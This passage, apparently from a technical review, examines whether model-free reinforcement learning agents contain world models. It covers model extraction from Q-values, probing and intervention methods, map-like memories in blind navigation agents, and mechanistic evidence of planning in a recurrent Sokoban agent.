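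Adamczyk proved a similar threshold for single goals and tested it on groups of 20 reward functions in the same small environment. The method predicted every next state correctly when the values were precise, but made mistakes when they were less precise. It tolerated larger errors in the values when the gaps between states were larger.

In stochastic environments there is no such threshold, and the error in the recovered probabilities grows gradually with the error in the Q-values. It can grow quickly if some columns of M are nearly weighted sums of others. In the most favourable case, the agent has one policy and one goal for each state, and Q-values with a total error of ε give probabilities with a total error of at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε). If ε is 0.01, this limit is about 0.04.

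### Extracting models from trained networks

Letcher and colleagues prove that with as many goals as states, almost any table of numbers has exactly one transition function that fits it, although some of the "probabilities" may be negative. Even an untrained network's Q-values would therefore have a unique solution, so finding one is not evidence that an agent has learned anything. A more informative test is whether the solution matches the real environment.

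The agents learned with PQN, a recent version of Q-learning for neural networks, and hindsight experience replay, which lets an agent learn from past experience as if it had been pursuing a different goal. The model extracted from them was then compared with the true transitions and used to plan for goals that were not part of the training.

The first environment was FourRooms, a grid with 68 open cells in four connected rooms. Here the new goals were to reach a target cell while avoiding forbidden cells.

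| Variant of FourRooms | Result of a move | Training goals used | Goals the theory requires | Return when planning for new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | always the chosen direction | 1 | 1 | optimal |
| Windy | the chosen direction half the time, otherwise a quarter turn to either side | 4 | 4, if the outsider knows which cells are within reach | within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | deterministic, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | 68 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

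The teleporting variant needed far fewer goals than the theorem requires. The theorem has to cover environments in which any action might lead to any state, while most moves in the variant have only one possible result.

The second environment was Reacher, a simulated robot arm with two joints. Its state consists of the angles and angular velocities of the joints, along with the position of the fingertip, which follows from the angles. The agent trained on only four goals, each to bring the fingertip close to a different point around the base, although the theorem for goals of this kind would require infinitely many.

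The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, where always guessing the average would usually score 1. Yet the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then used the model to plan for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far from the base, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of angular velocities. The resulting policies were close to optimal for all three, although no training goal had rewarded an angle or a velocity. Successor features based on the fingertip's position could not have handled the angle and velocity goals.

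One likely reason poor Q-values can give a good model is that the Bellman equation compares the values of successive states, so errors that the states share mostly cancel. Suppose every Q-value in Reacher is too high by 1. The discount factor is 0.99, so one side of the equation is too high by 1 and the other by 0.99, and for the true next state the two sides differ by only 0.01.

The third environment was MountainCar, the hill-climbing task from the studies of MuZero. The model extracted from an agent trained on four goals for the car's position had an error of 0.0067. Planning inside this model also worked for new kinds of goals, such as reaching a certain speed or climbing the hill without going too fast. A second agent was trained on four goals for the car's velocity, and the models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher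 and colleagues conclude that agents with very different goals can encode nearly the same model.

### How much does the extractor contribute?

P-learning's input had an error of 0.57, while the extracted model's error was 0.00012, so the accuracy might come from the extractor, the network that P-learning trains to be the model, rather than from the agent. Letcher and colleagues built useful knowledge into the extractor. In Reacher and MountainCar, it outputs the current state plus a learned change, which is close to zero before training. It therefore starts by predicting that nothing moves, which is nearly correct over one short time step. The error of 0.00012 should be compared with the error of this initial prediction, which may already be small.

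The FourRooms experiments also made extraction easier. In the windy variant, the extractor considered only the agent's own cell and its four neighbours, which left five unknown probabilities for each action instead of 68. In the deterministic variant, the researchers added random amounts to the rewards so that a single goal would be enough. The result therefore does not show that an agent with one ordinary goal, such as reaching the exit, would have a recoverable model.

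Some of the transfer to new goals probably also depends on the extractor. In Reacher, P-learning fitted the model on states with angular velocities between −1 and 1, but the velocity goal was to reach 2 in both joints. To plan for that goal, the model had to extrapolate beyond those states.

The similarity of the two MountainCar models is also ambiguous. The models are wrong in almost the same way, even though their agents had very different goals. If each model's errors came from its own agent's Q-values, the errors should differ more. The similar errors suggest a common source, which could be the kind of extractor used for both models.

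The strongest evidence that the agent matters comes from an experiment that varied the agents but not the extraction method. Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher agents on the same four goals with 42 different network sizes, from one layer of 32 units to six layers of 2,048, with ten runs for each size. Agents with higher returns on these goals tended to yield extracted models with lower error (rank correlation −0.98, 95% confidence interval −0.99 to −0.95). Policies planned inside those agents' models also tended to earn higher returns on the new goals (correlation 0.95). Similar correlations held during training.

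The extractor produced more accurate models from better agents, so the Q-values of those agents must contain more usable information about the dynamics. The extractor therefore can't supply all the accuracy, but the rank correlation doesn't show how much of it comes from the Q-values. Applying the same extractor to untrained networks and reporting how much worse the models were would measure this more directly.

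The correlation could also arise without the agent using a model, because larger networks can learn more accurate Q-values, which both lead to better choices and make the Bellman equation easier to invert.

### What the outsider recovers

An extracted model can differ from anything the agent has experienced. In the transition revaluation with the original five rooms, rooms 4 and 5 give rewards of 10 and 1. After rooms 2 and 3 have swapped destinations, only the Q-learner's Q-values in room 1 are out of date.

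| Move | Q-value | Best match in M | Where the move really leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left from room 1 | 9 | room 3 | room 2 |
| Right from room 1 | 0.9 | room 2 | room 3 |
| On from room 2 | 1 | room 5 | room 5 |
| On from room 3 | 10 | room 4 | room 4 |

Entering room 3 is now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as the old Q-value for going Left. The outsider is therefore right about the two doors that changed but wrong about the two that didn't. Going Left is the best choice in the resulting model, so the agent's mistake looks sensible.

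Letcher and colleagues say that a model that fits the Q-values is one possible subjective belief of the agent. That description needs care in this example, because the agent has never gone Left and arrived in room 3, and nothing in its experience suggested that the doors of room 1 had changed. The false model comes from assuming that the Q-values are consistent with one another, but they are not.

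The same caution applies to the "hidden generalisation capabilities" that Letcher and colleagues attribute to their agents. The Reacher agent's Q-values contained enough information to reach a target velocity, but the agent had no way of pursuing that goal. The researchers extracted the model, specified the new reward and ran the planner. Their results are good evidence that model-free training can produce a recoverable model, which the experiments in *General agents contain world models* could not show because they used model-based agents. However, Letcher and colleagues did not test whether the agent itself uses such a model.

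The method also does not yet apply to agents that learn no Q-values, or to environments where the agent sees only part of the state. In continuous stochastic environments, the theorems cover only agents that follow the same policy for every goal. Letcher and colleagues tested the method only in environments with at most 68 cells or a few continuous variables. They note that learning a model directly is more efficient for anyone who can interact with the environment, so P-learning is mainly useful for examining or repurposing an existing agent.

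## When information about the world counts as a model

P-learning can extract an accurate model from an agent that has no way of using one. The claim that such an agent nevertheless has a model of its environment rests on three premises:

1. The agent's choices or values determine the transition function, at least approximately.
2. If they determine the transition function, the agent contains all the information in it.
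3. An agent that contains all this information has a model of its environment.

The recovery theorems establish the first premise for agents that are competent or have accurate Q-values across enough goals. The second premise is only partly true, because the outsider also relies on facts that the agent may not contain, such as the reward for each goal.

The third premise is the weakest. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but someone can remember the number without having factored it. Similarly, an agent's policy can determine the probability that Left leads to room 2, even if nothing in the agent computes it. *General agents contain world models* calls learning a competent policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. That equivalence describes what an outsider could work out from the policy, which may be very different from what the agent does.

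### A table with an answer for every goal

The agent discussed earlier merely looks up each goal's best action in a table. Suppose it is in the building where Left leads from room 1 to room 2 with probability 0.8. The outsider offers it the bets described earlier, notes the number of successes k at which its opening move switches to Left, and divides k by the number of tries to estimate that probability.

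A planner that stores the number 0.8 and calculates each bet makes the same choices as the table agent. The difference appears when someone changes the planner's stored 0.8 to 0.6 and changes one table entry so that the table agent goes Left for k = 3 with five tries.

| Agent | Switch with 5 tries | Estimate | Switch with 10 tries | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, before the change | k = 4 | 0.8 | k = 8 | 0.8 |
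| Planner, after the change | k = 3 | 0.6 | k = 6 | 0.6 |
| Table, after the change | k = 3 | 0.6 | k = 8 | 0.8 |

The planner uses one stored probability for all its bets, so they remain consistent. Each entry in the agent's table affects only one bet. The outsider combines the entries into a probability, but the agent never does, so a model can be recovered from the table even though the agent doesn't represent one.

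If the entries together count as a model because they carry the information and the agent acts on them, then every agent that acts well enough has a model by definition. Saying that an agent has a model would then add nothing to saying that it acts well.

A better defence is that no real agent could be such a table. A goal's target can be any set of state-action pairs. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 pairs and 2¹⁰⁰ sets, more than 10³⁰, while the transition function has only 2,000 entries. An agent that can handle all these goals must work out its answers from something more compact, and a transition function is an obvious candidate. However, the recovery procedure with 25 tries uses only about 50,000 goals, and a table of that size would fit on a phone. The agent could also work out its answers from a compact set of rules that doesn't include a transition function.

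Success in unfamiliar situations is also evidence against a table. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Its moves were legal 99.98% of the time even when its training data left out a quarter of the game tree. A table of memorised games would have had no entry for many of the test positions. Yetman points out, however, that a table can reproduce any finite set of inputs and outputs, and that simple rules of thumb can also succeed in new situations. Yetman therefore concludes that behaviour alone cannot settle the question, so researchers have to look inside the network.

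### Conditions on the inside of a network

The definition by Li and colleagues specifies what to look for. Let w be the state of the world, x the network's input, y its output, and z the activations of an intermediate layer, meaning the numbers that its units produce. A model is a simplified description of the world, m = φ(w). For a robot vacuum cleaner, w might be everything in the living room and m the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if

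g(z) = φ(w)

for some simple function g, such as a weighted sum. The equation only has to hold approximately. The function φ must be simple too, or at least understandable to people. Otherwise, researchers could pick any g and define the model as whatever comes out.

Li and colleagues add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input x. If one can, the network may only have passed on what it received.
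- The model is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output y. A network that people train to report the mood of a text will obviously contain information about mood.
- The model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it.

One example is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit in it tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote positive text when researchers fixed this unit at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another. The unit therefore had a causal effect on the text, although it did not determine the next character by itself.

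The definition covers only representations of the current state, but its conditions also suggest a test for a represented model of dynamics. The agent's activations should indicate what would follow from several possible actions, including ones the agent does not take, and an equally simple function of the input should not indicate the same thing. If researchers alter the predicted result of an action, the agent's choice should change in the way the new prediction warrants. The table of best actions fails this test because it contains no predicted results to alter.

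*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also defines a world model as a predictor of the next state given the current state and an action, and treats its use in planning as a separate property. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes "implicit world models", whose representations capture regularities such as the persistence of objects and can guide behaviour without simulating the future. In this looser sense, a good state representation may already be a world model.

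### Linear probes

A linear probe is the usual way to test whether activations contain some piece of information. Researchers freeze the network, record its activations in many situations, and label each situation with a feature, such as the position of a piece or, in research on planning, a future move. They fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label, and test it on new situations. If it succeeds, the information is present in a form that later layers could easily use. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since the network might store it in a more complicated form.

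A probe's success can be misleading when the feature it predicts is the result of an action. Suppose a network in the original five rooms has one input for each room, set to 1 for the current room and 0 for the others, and only copies these inputs to the next layer. A linear probe can still learn to predict perfectly which room each action leads to, with a weight of 1 from each room to its successor. The transition function is then in the probe's weights, not the network's. *General agents contain world models* notes that probing can leave it unclear whether a model is in the agent, the probe, or the two together.

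Researchers therefore compare the probe's accuracy with baselines. They can train the same kind of probe on the raw input, which directly tests the "learned" condition and would rule out the copying network. They can also train it on the activations of an untrained network with the same design, since even random weights preserve much of the input. Finally, they can train it on arbitrary labels to see whether it can succeed by memorising them.

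Even information that passes these checks may make little difference to behaviour. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four versions of a learned model for planning in PushT, a simulated block-pushing task. Linear probes explained 89% to 90% of the variation in the state in all four versions, but success in the task ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%, so the probe results were almost no help in predicting which version would plan well.

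### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether a network uses the information by changing its activations and observing the effect on its behaviour. For Othello-GPT, researchers trained a probe on the activations to classify each square as holding one of the current player's pieces, one of the opponent's, or none. They then changed the activations so that the probe classified one piece as the other player's. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even though its input still described the original one.

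*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports interventions on two networks that had learned to simulate Breakout and Pong. The interventions confirmed that the networks use their representations of the game state, with correlations above 0.95. Both networks were explicitly trained to predict future observations. Intervening on a model-free agent is harder to interpret, because researchers must also use the results to help establish that the agent contains a predictor at all.

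The results need careful interpretation because, as Yetman explains, changing the activations may have no effect if the network has a second route to the same output. The same activations may also encode several features, so a change in behaviour might come from altering a feature other than the one being studied. Researchers can check for this by testing whether probes for the other features give the same readings after the intervention.

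*General agents contain world models* makes a more fundamental objection, that using an interventional test to show that an agent has a model "risks circular reasoning". The test requires the agent to adapt its behaviour appropriately when researchers alter its supposed model. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model of its environment, so requiring such adaptation amounts to assuming that the agent has a model.

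The objection fails because researchers observe whether the agent adapts rather than assuming that it does. The table of best actions shows that an agent can fail to adapt. If adaptation implies a model, then observing adaptation is good evidence for one. The same objection would count against the paper's theorem, which assumes competence and derives a model from it. The paper defends that assumption by pointing out that competence can be measured. An intervention's effects can be measured too, so the same defense applies to them.

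Still, there is a real risk behind the objection. The theorem requires adaptation to a large set of changes, while an experiment may include only a few. If researchers try many layers and intervention strengths but report only the combination that worked, they have partly built the conclusion into the test. They could reduce this risk by choosing the layer and strength in advance and by making equally large changes in random directions for comparison.

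### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The best-known evidence of spatial representation in model-free agents comes from *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023). Its agents had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar simulated house without vision or touch. Their only inputs were the goal's location and their own position and heading relative to the start. At each step, an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees, or stop. Its memory was a recurrent network with no built-in map. The network learned through a version of PPO, with rewards for approaching and reaching the goal.

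In 18 houses they had not trained in, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means always succeeding by the shortest path and a failure counts as zero. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall in the way scored 46%, even with perfect advice about which way to turn at each wall. Agents that remembered only the latest observation almost never succeeded, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps. Agents trained in a single house learned its shortest paths and failed completely in other houses.

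Wijmans and colleagues tested what the memory contained by copying it into a second agent of the same design after the first agent had reached its goal. The second agent, which had trained separately to use such memories, started in the same house. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, and it did equally well on the way back from the goal to the start. It skipped many of the first agent's detours and sometimes cut through space the first agent had never crossed.

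The memory accounts for only part of the rise from 62.9% to 85.0%. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network that had followed the same path, also did better than the original agents. Second agents with the trained memory outperformed these controls by 13 percentage points.

The researchers also trained a separate network, called a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. The overlap between the predicted and real free space, as a share of their combined area, averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network. Some of this accuracy came from the decoder, which had learned what houses usually look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor. For agents with a depth camera, the untrained network's memory did slightly better than the trained one's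 on the same measure, at 42.9% against 40.1%, but the trained memory did better on another measure.

The comparison with untrained networks is good evidence that the blind agents learned to store information about the layout. It is less certain that they used it as a map. Restricting the memory harmed the original agents, so they used something in it. The shortcuts show what the memory makes possible, but they came from second agents trained to exploit it, so they don't show how the original agents chose their moves.

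A map is also not quite a world model in the sense used here. The house changes between episodes, so its layout is a hidden part of the current state, and a map of it is a state representation. The layout does determine what some actions will do, because walls block movement. But in the clearest probe result, a linear probe detected with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. To find a represented model of dynamics, researchers would have to test whether the activations indicate, before the agent moves, which moves would cause a collision.

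One experiment came closer. With the position sensor switched off, second agents could often complete trips of up to five metres using only the transplanted memory and their previous actions, so they must have tracked where their moves had taken them, including any collisions. But this ability, too, came from additional training.

### What a diamond is worth in Crafter

The Crafter study by Naderi and colleagues examined the critic, the network that estimates values during PPO training. The agent has no memory of earlier steps. It gets a reward of 1 for its first diamond, which it can collect only with an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 states in which an agent with an iron pickaxe was about to collect its first diamond. They made four versions of each state, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe, and expected the critic to give the highest value to the version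 with both.

| Test | Version that should have the highest value | States that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | diamond and iron pickaxe | 3,330 of 3,483 (95.6%) |
| Iron | iron and stone pickaxe | 5,757 of 6,567 (87.7%) |
| Plant | ripe plant instead of unripe | 1,870 of 1,883 (99.3%) |

The critic's estimates clearly respond to things that matter under the rules, but much simpler critics would also pass the test. A critic that adds 0.5 for a visible diamond and 0.5 for an iron pickaxe would give the highest value to the version with both, even though it values the diamond equally with or without the pickaxe. Ruling this out would require checking that the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe. The researchers did make a similar comparison for water and food, which usually added the most value when the agent was short of them and in poor health.

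Even that stronger result would not require a prediction of the next state. Consider a critic that adds 1 if a diamond and an iron pickaxe are both present and subtracts 0.1 for a pickaxe. The four versions get the following values:

- diamond and pickaxe: 0.9
- diamond only: 0
- pickaxe only: −0.1
- neither: 0

A second critic could predict that the next action will put a diamond in the inventory, add the reward of 1, and subtract the same 0.1. Only this critic predicts what happens next, but it would give the same values as the first in all four cases, so the order of the values can't distinguish them. The experiment changes the network's input and records its output, but it doesn't show how the network computes one from the other.

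Failing the test would not show that a critic lacks information about the rules either. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, but the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues explain that the critic uses the inventory to measure progress. Each achievement earns its reward only once per episode, so an agent with more tools usually has less reward left to earn. In 89.1% of episodes, replacing an early inventory with a later one lowered the estimated value in both early and late situations. A state's value depends on the rules and everything else that affects future reward, so we cannot isolate the effect of the rules from that number alone.

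The critic also does not receive an action as input. It estimates the value of a state under the agent's current policy, whereas a world model has to distinguish the results of different actions. PPO uses the critic only in training, and the policy chooses the moves, so finding a predictor in the critic would not show that the agent uses one when it plays. Researchers could look for a predictor in the policy network by probing for what the inventory would contain after each possible action, then altering that prediction to see whether the agent's action changes.

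## Planning found inside a model-free Sokoban agent

Researchers studying a model-free agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban went further than the Crafter study. They found what look like plans in the agent's activations, and when they altered these plans, the agent carried out the altered versions.

### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 area. The agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every step.

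*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent that most of this research examines. Its network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, whose memory is arranged as a grid. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, so its memory resembles 32 maps, called channels. A square's new numbers depend on the old numbers of that square and its neighbours. The weights that combine them, called a kernel, are the same for every square.

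The standard version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. A final part of the network turns the memory into a policy and a value estimate, and the memory carries over to the next move. Guez and colleagues trained the network with an actor-critic method. They gave it no simulator or search procedure and did not train it to predict the next board.

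### The case from behaviour

Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach. They argued that an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from limited data, and do better with more time to compute before acting.

The DRC did well on all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large feedforward network (a ResNet) and 84% for I2A, an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%, while I2A's fell by 34%. When trained on just 10,000 levels, the DRC did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels. A smaller DRC with one layer and one tick did 33.5% worse.

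To test whether extra thinking time helps, the researchers forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The DRC then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. An LSTM without a grid-shaped memory did not improve.

Heuristics could explain these results too. Rules such as "push a box across open floor towards a target" and "keep boxes out of corners" also apply to new levels and to extra boxes, and an agent might learn them from relatively few examples. Thinking time could help such an agent because detailed information spreads only one square with each update of a layer, so a distant wall might take several ticks to affect the numbers at a box's square. The extra steps would help the agent assess its next move, even if the network never represented any later move.

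*HRM-Agent* (2025), a study of a recurrent network in mazes with doors that open and close, leaves the same gap. The paper infers that the network can plan paths because simple heuristics would not reach the goal quickly. Guez and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of mechanism. They asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should be denied that label just because of how it worked inside.

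### Reading a plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. To define planning without assuming an explicit model, they set three conditions. The agent must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions.

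They trained their own DRC and used linear probes to look for two pieces of information about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

Both questions have five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), and the rest of the episode shows which is correct. A probe that read only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer predicted the answers far better than a probe that read the board itself. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares improved the predictions very little. The network therefore stores information about what will happen at a square in the numbers for that square. The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing.

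An agent that only reacts to its surroundings can also behave predictably, so accurate probes are not enough to show planning. Bush and colleagues therefore made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded the arrows after each tick. The arrows matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks. The board had not changed, so the improvement came from the network's own computation.

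The arrows tended to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, with several routes growing at once. In one level, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues treat such revisions as evidence for their second condition, evaluation. This is the weakest part of their case, because it rests on individual examples rather than a measured prediction of how good each plan is.

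They also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more accurate arrows also gained more from thinking time. This links the decoded plans to the behaviour Guez and colleagues observed.

### Making the agent take the longer route

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one set of levels the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

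| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | With random patterns | Box takes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between patterns, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Almost any disruption of the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent along the long one. The third layer gives the clearest result for boxes. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded arrows also followed the long route after successful interventions, so the agent seems to have formed a different plan.

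These levels were simple, and the researchers made each set of 200 by rotating and mirroring 25 designs. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on 24,000 data points from difficult levels. When they altered the agent's representation of the direction of a box's next push, the agent pushed the box in the new direction 49.3% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. Altering the representation of the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% on the more generous count. In difficult levels, the decoded routes for boxes therefore influence the agent's behavior much more than the decoded routes for the agent itself.

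### Pacing to gain time

The 2024 study also distinguishes having a plan from searching for one, which it defines as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. The DRC has plans, since a probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a value attached to each plan, and the thinking time that a level required did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

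The same study found that the agent often walks in a small circle near the start of a level without touching a box. This lowers its reward, but it gives the network more ticks before it makes an irreversible push. The agent's decoded plans were worse than usual when it began to circle, and they improved about 60% faster while it circled than at other times. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

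Pacing is hard to explain if the network only reacts to the current board, because after each circle the board is the same and only the network's memory has changed.

### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) moved from probing the network to studying its weights. They inspected all 96 channels in the DRC's three layers and classified 59 as path channels. For example, a high number at a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed down. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan two pushes in different directions across the same square.

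The network builds a path in four stages, which overlap in practice:

1. Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each path by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Separate, weaker kernels let a path turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The extension kernels carry these back along a path that has hit an obstacle, which erases its last few steps.
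4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all.

This example has nine squares in three rows, with A, B and C at the top, D, E and F in the middle, and G, H and I at the bottom. The box is on A, the target is I, and E is a wall. There are walls below the bottom row and to the right of the last column, but the squares above and to the left are open, so the agent can get behind the box. The box can reach the target through G (down, down, right, right) or through C (right, right, down, down). The table leaves out activations on other squares.

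| Stage | Route through G | Route through C |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the board | A down, H right | A right, F down |
| One extension from each end | A down, D down, G right, H right | A right, B right, C down, F down |
| Winner-takes-all on A | A down remains | A right disappears |

One extension completes both routes. Pushing the box down from D puts it on G, which is on the half of the route that started from the target. Working forwards from the box alone would have taken three extensions.

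The network still has to break the tie on A. Suppose both directions start at 1, and in each round "down" becomes 1.5 times its own number minus 0.6 times the number for "right", while "right" becomes 1.3 times its own number minus 0.6 times the number for "down". (These weights are invented, but in the real network the down channel also reinforced itself more strongly.) After the first round, down is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 and right is 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7. After the second they are 0.93 and 0.37, and after the third they are 1.17 and −0.08. The box will go down, and the negative number on A then spreads along the route through C and erases that route.

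If F were also a wall, the path from the box would run along the top row, turn down at C and hit F. The negative number at F would spread back to C, B and A, weakening the push to the right before the two routes competed.

### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their classification by erasing the information that groups of channels had stored earlier, leaving only what the network could recompute from the board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Part of that difference could be due to the number of channels erased, so they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

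Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for probes on the generous count. For the agent's own movements, direct editing succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probes. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

To test the pruning, the researchers made the negative numbers at obstacles positive. In one level, the network then drew a path straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented the neighbouring part of the path from being erased in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other functions.

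Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, so the structure is not an accident of one training run. Most of these networks also showed the winner-takes-all pattern clearly.

Understanding the kernels also let the researchers repair a failure. On boards much larger than the 10×10 grids used in training (outer walls included), the numbers along a path faded before its two halves met. Multiplying the weights of the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 stopped this fading on long paths, and the network solved a 40×40 level it had previously failed to solve. The factor is given as 1.4 in the paper's main text, but according to the appendix, the plan got stuck in a loop at that setting. To run the network on large boards, the researchers had to replace its final part, which accepts only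 one board size, with a small probe that reads off the next action.

### How much of a transition model is it?

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the extension kernels as part of a learned transition model. The kernels do predict some consequences of actions, namely that a box moves one square in the direction of a push and that a wall stops it. The network represents these consequences even for pushes it never makes, such as those on the losing route. When the researchers falsified the information about a wall, the plan changed to fit the false information. The table of best actions discussed earlier would fail this test.

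But a full transition function takes the whole board and one of the agent's four moves, and returns the whole next board. An extension kernel deals with one box and its neighbouring squares, and does not produce a new board. Other channels compute where the agent has to walk, partly by copying the box's path and shifting it by a square. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

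The kernels also mix facts about the environment with the agent's habits. A number in the "box down" channel at D means that the agent will push a box down from D, so extending a path from A to D predicts both where the box will land and what the agent will do next. The preference for straight paths over turns is one of the agent's habits, since the rules of Sokoban don't favour straight paths.

The path channels also don't track how much reward a path would lose, although every step reduces the reward. The network normally prefers short routes because their two halves meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two unfinished paths, one of 13 steps and one of 7, each two squares short of completion, and the network chose the longer one.

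Bush and colleagues report that the DRC revises its plans when walls appear or disappear in the middle of a level. This resembles a transition revaluation but is a weaker test, because the agent can see the change and the rule that walls block boxes stays the same. A stricter test would change a rule, for instance by making boxes slide two squares per push. The DRC's kernels are fixed after training, so they would presumably still predict that boxes move one square.

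The network's design also supplies part of the model. Each position in its memory corresponds to a square of the board, and its kernels connect neighbouring squares in the same way across the board. Pushes in Sokoban also move boxes to neighbouring squares by the same rule everywhere. The network therefore only had to learn the right direction and sign for each kernel once, instead of learning separately what a push does on each of the 64 squares. Guez and colleagues' LSTM with a flat memory, which lacked this structure, solved only 74% of levels.

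Still, the design has no built-in definition of a box, a wall or a push, and no built-in rule that paths should grow from both ends. More built-in structure also does not guarantee better results. Value iteration networks, whose layers imitate a standard planning algorithm, solved only 56% of levels in the same comparison. The DRC is best described as having learned a local model of how boxes move, in a network whose shape made such a model easy to learn.

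### Other agents and other games

Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, a small maze game with ghosts, and in a ResNet trained on Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a ResNet, too, represents its plan in a form that affects its actions. A ResNet has no memory between moves and must work out its plan again each time, so planning in Sokoban does not depend on recurrence. But both games take place on grids and both networks use convolutions, and Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

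*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) decoded plans from other recurrent Sokoban networks. At first, a network with four layers had a more complete plan than one with two. The smaller network caught up over the next few moves, and the two solved almost the same share of levels. This fits the idea that a network can spread its planning over several moves when it has less computation for each one.

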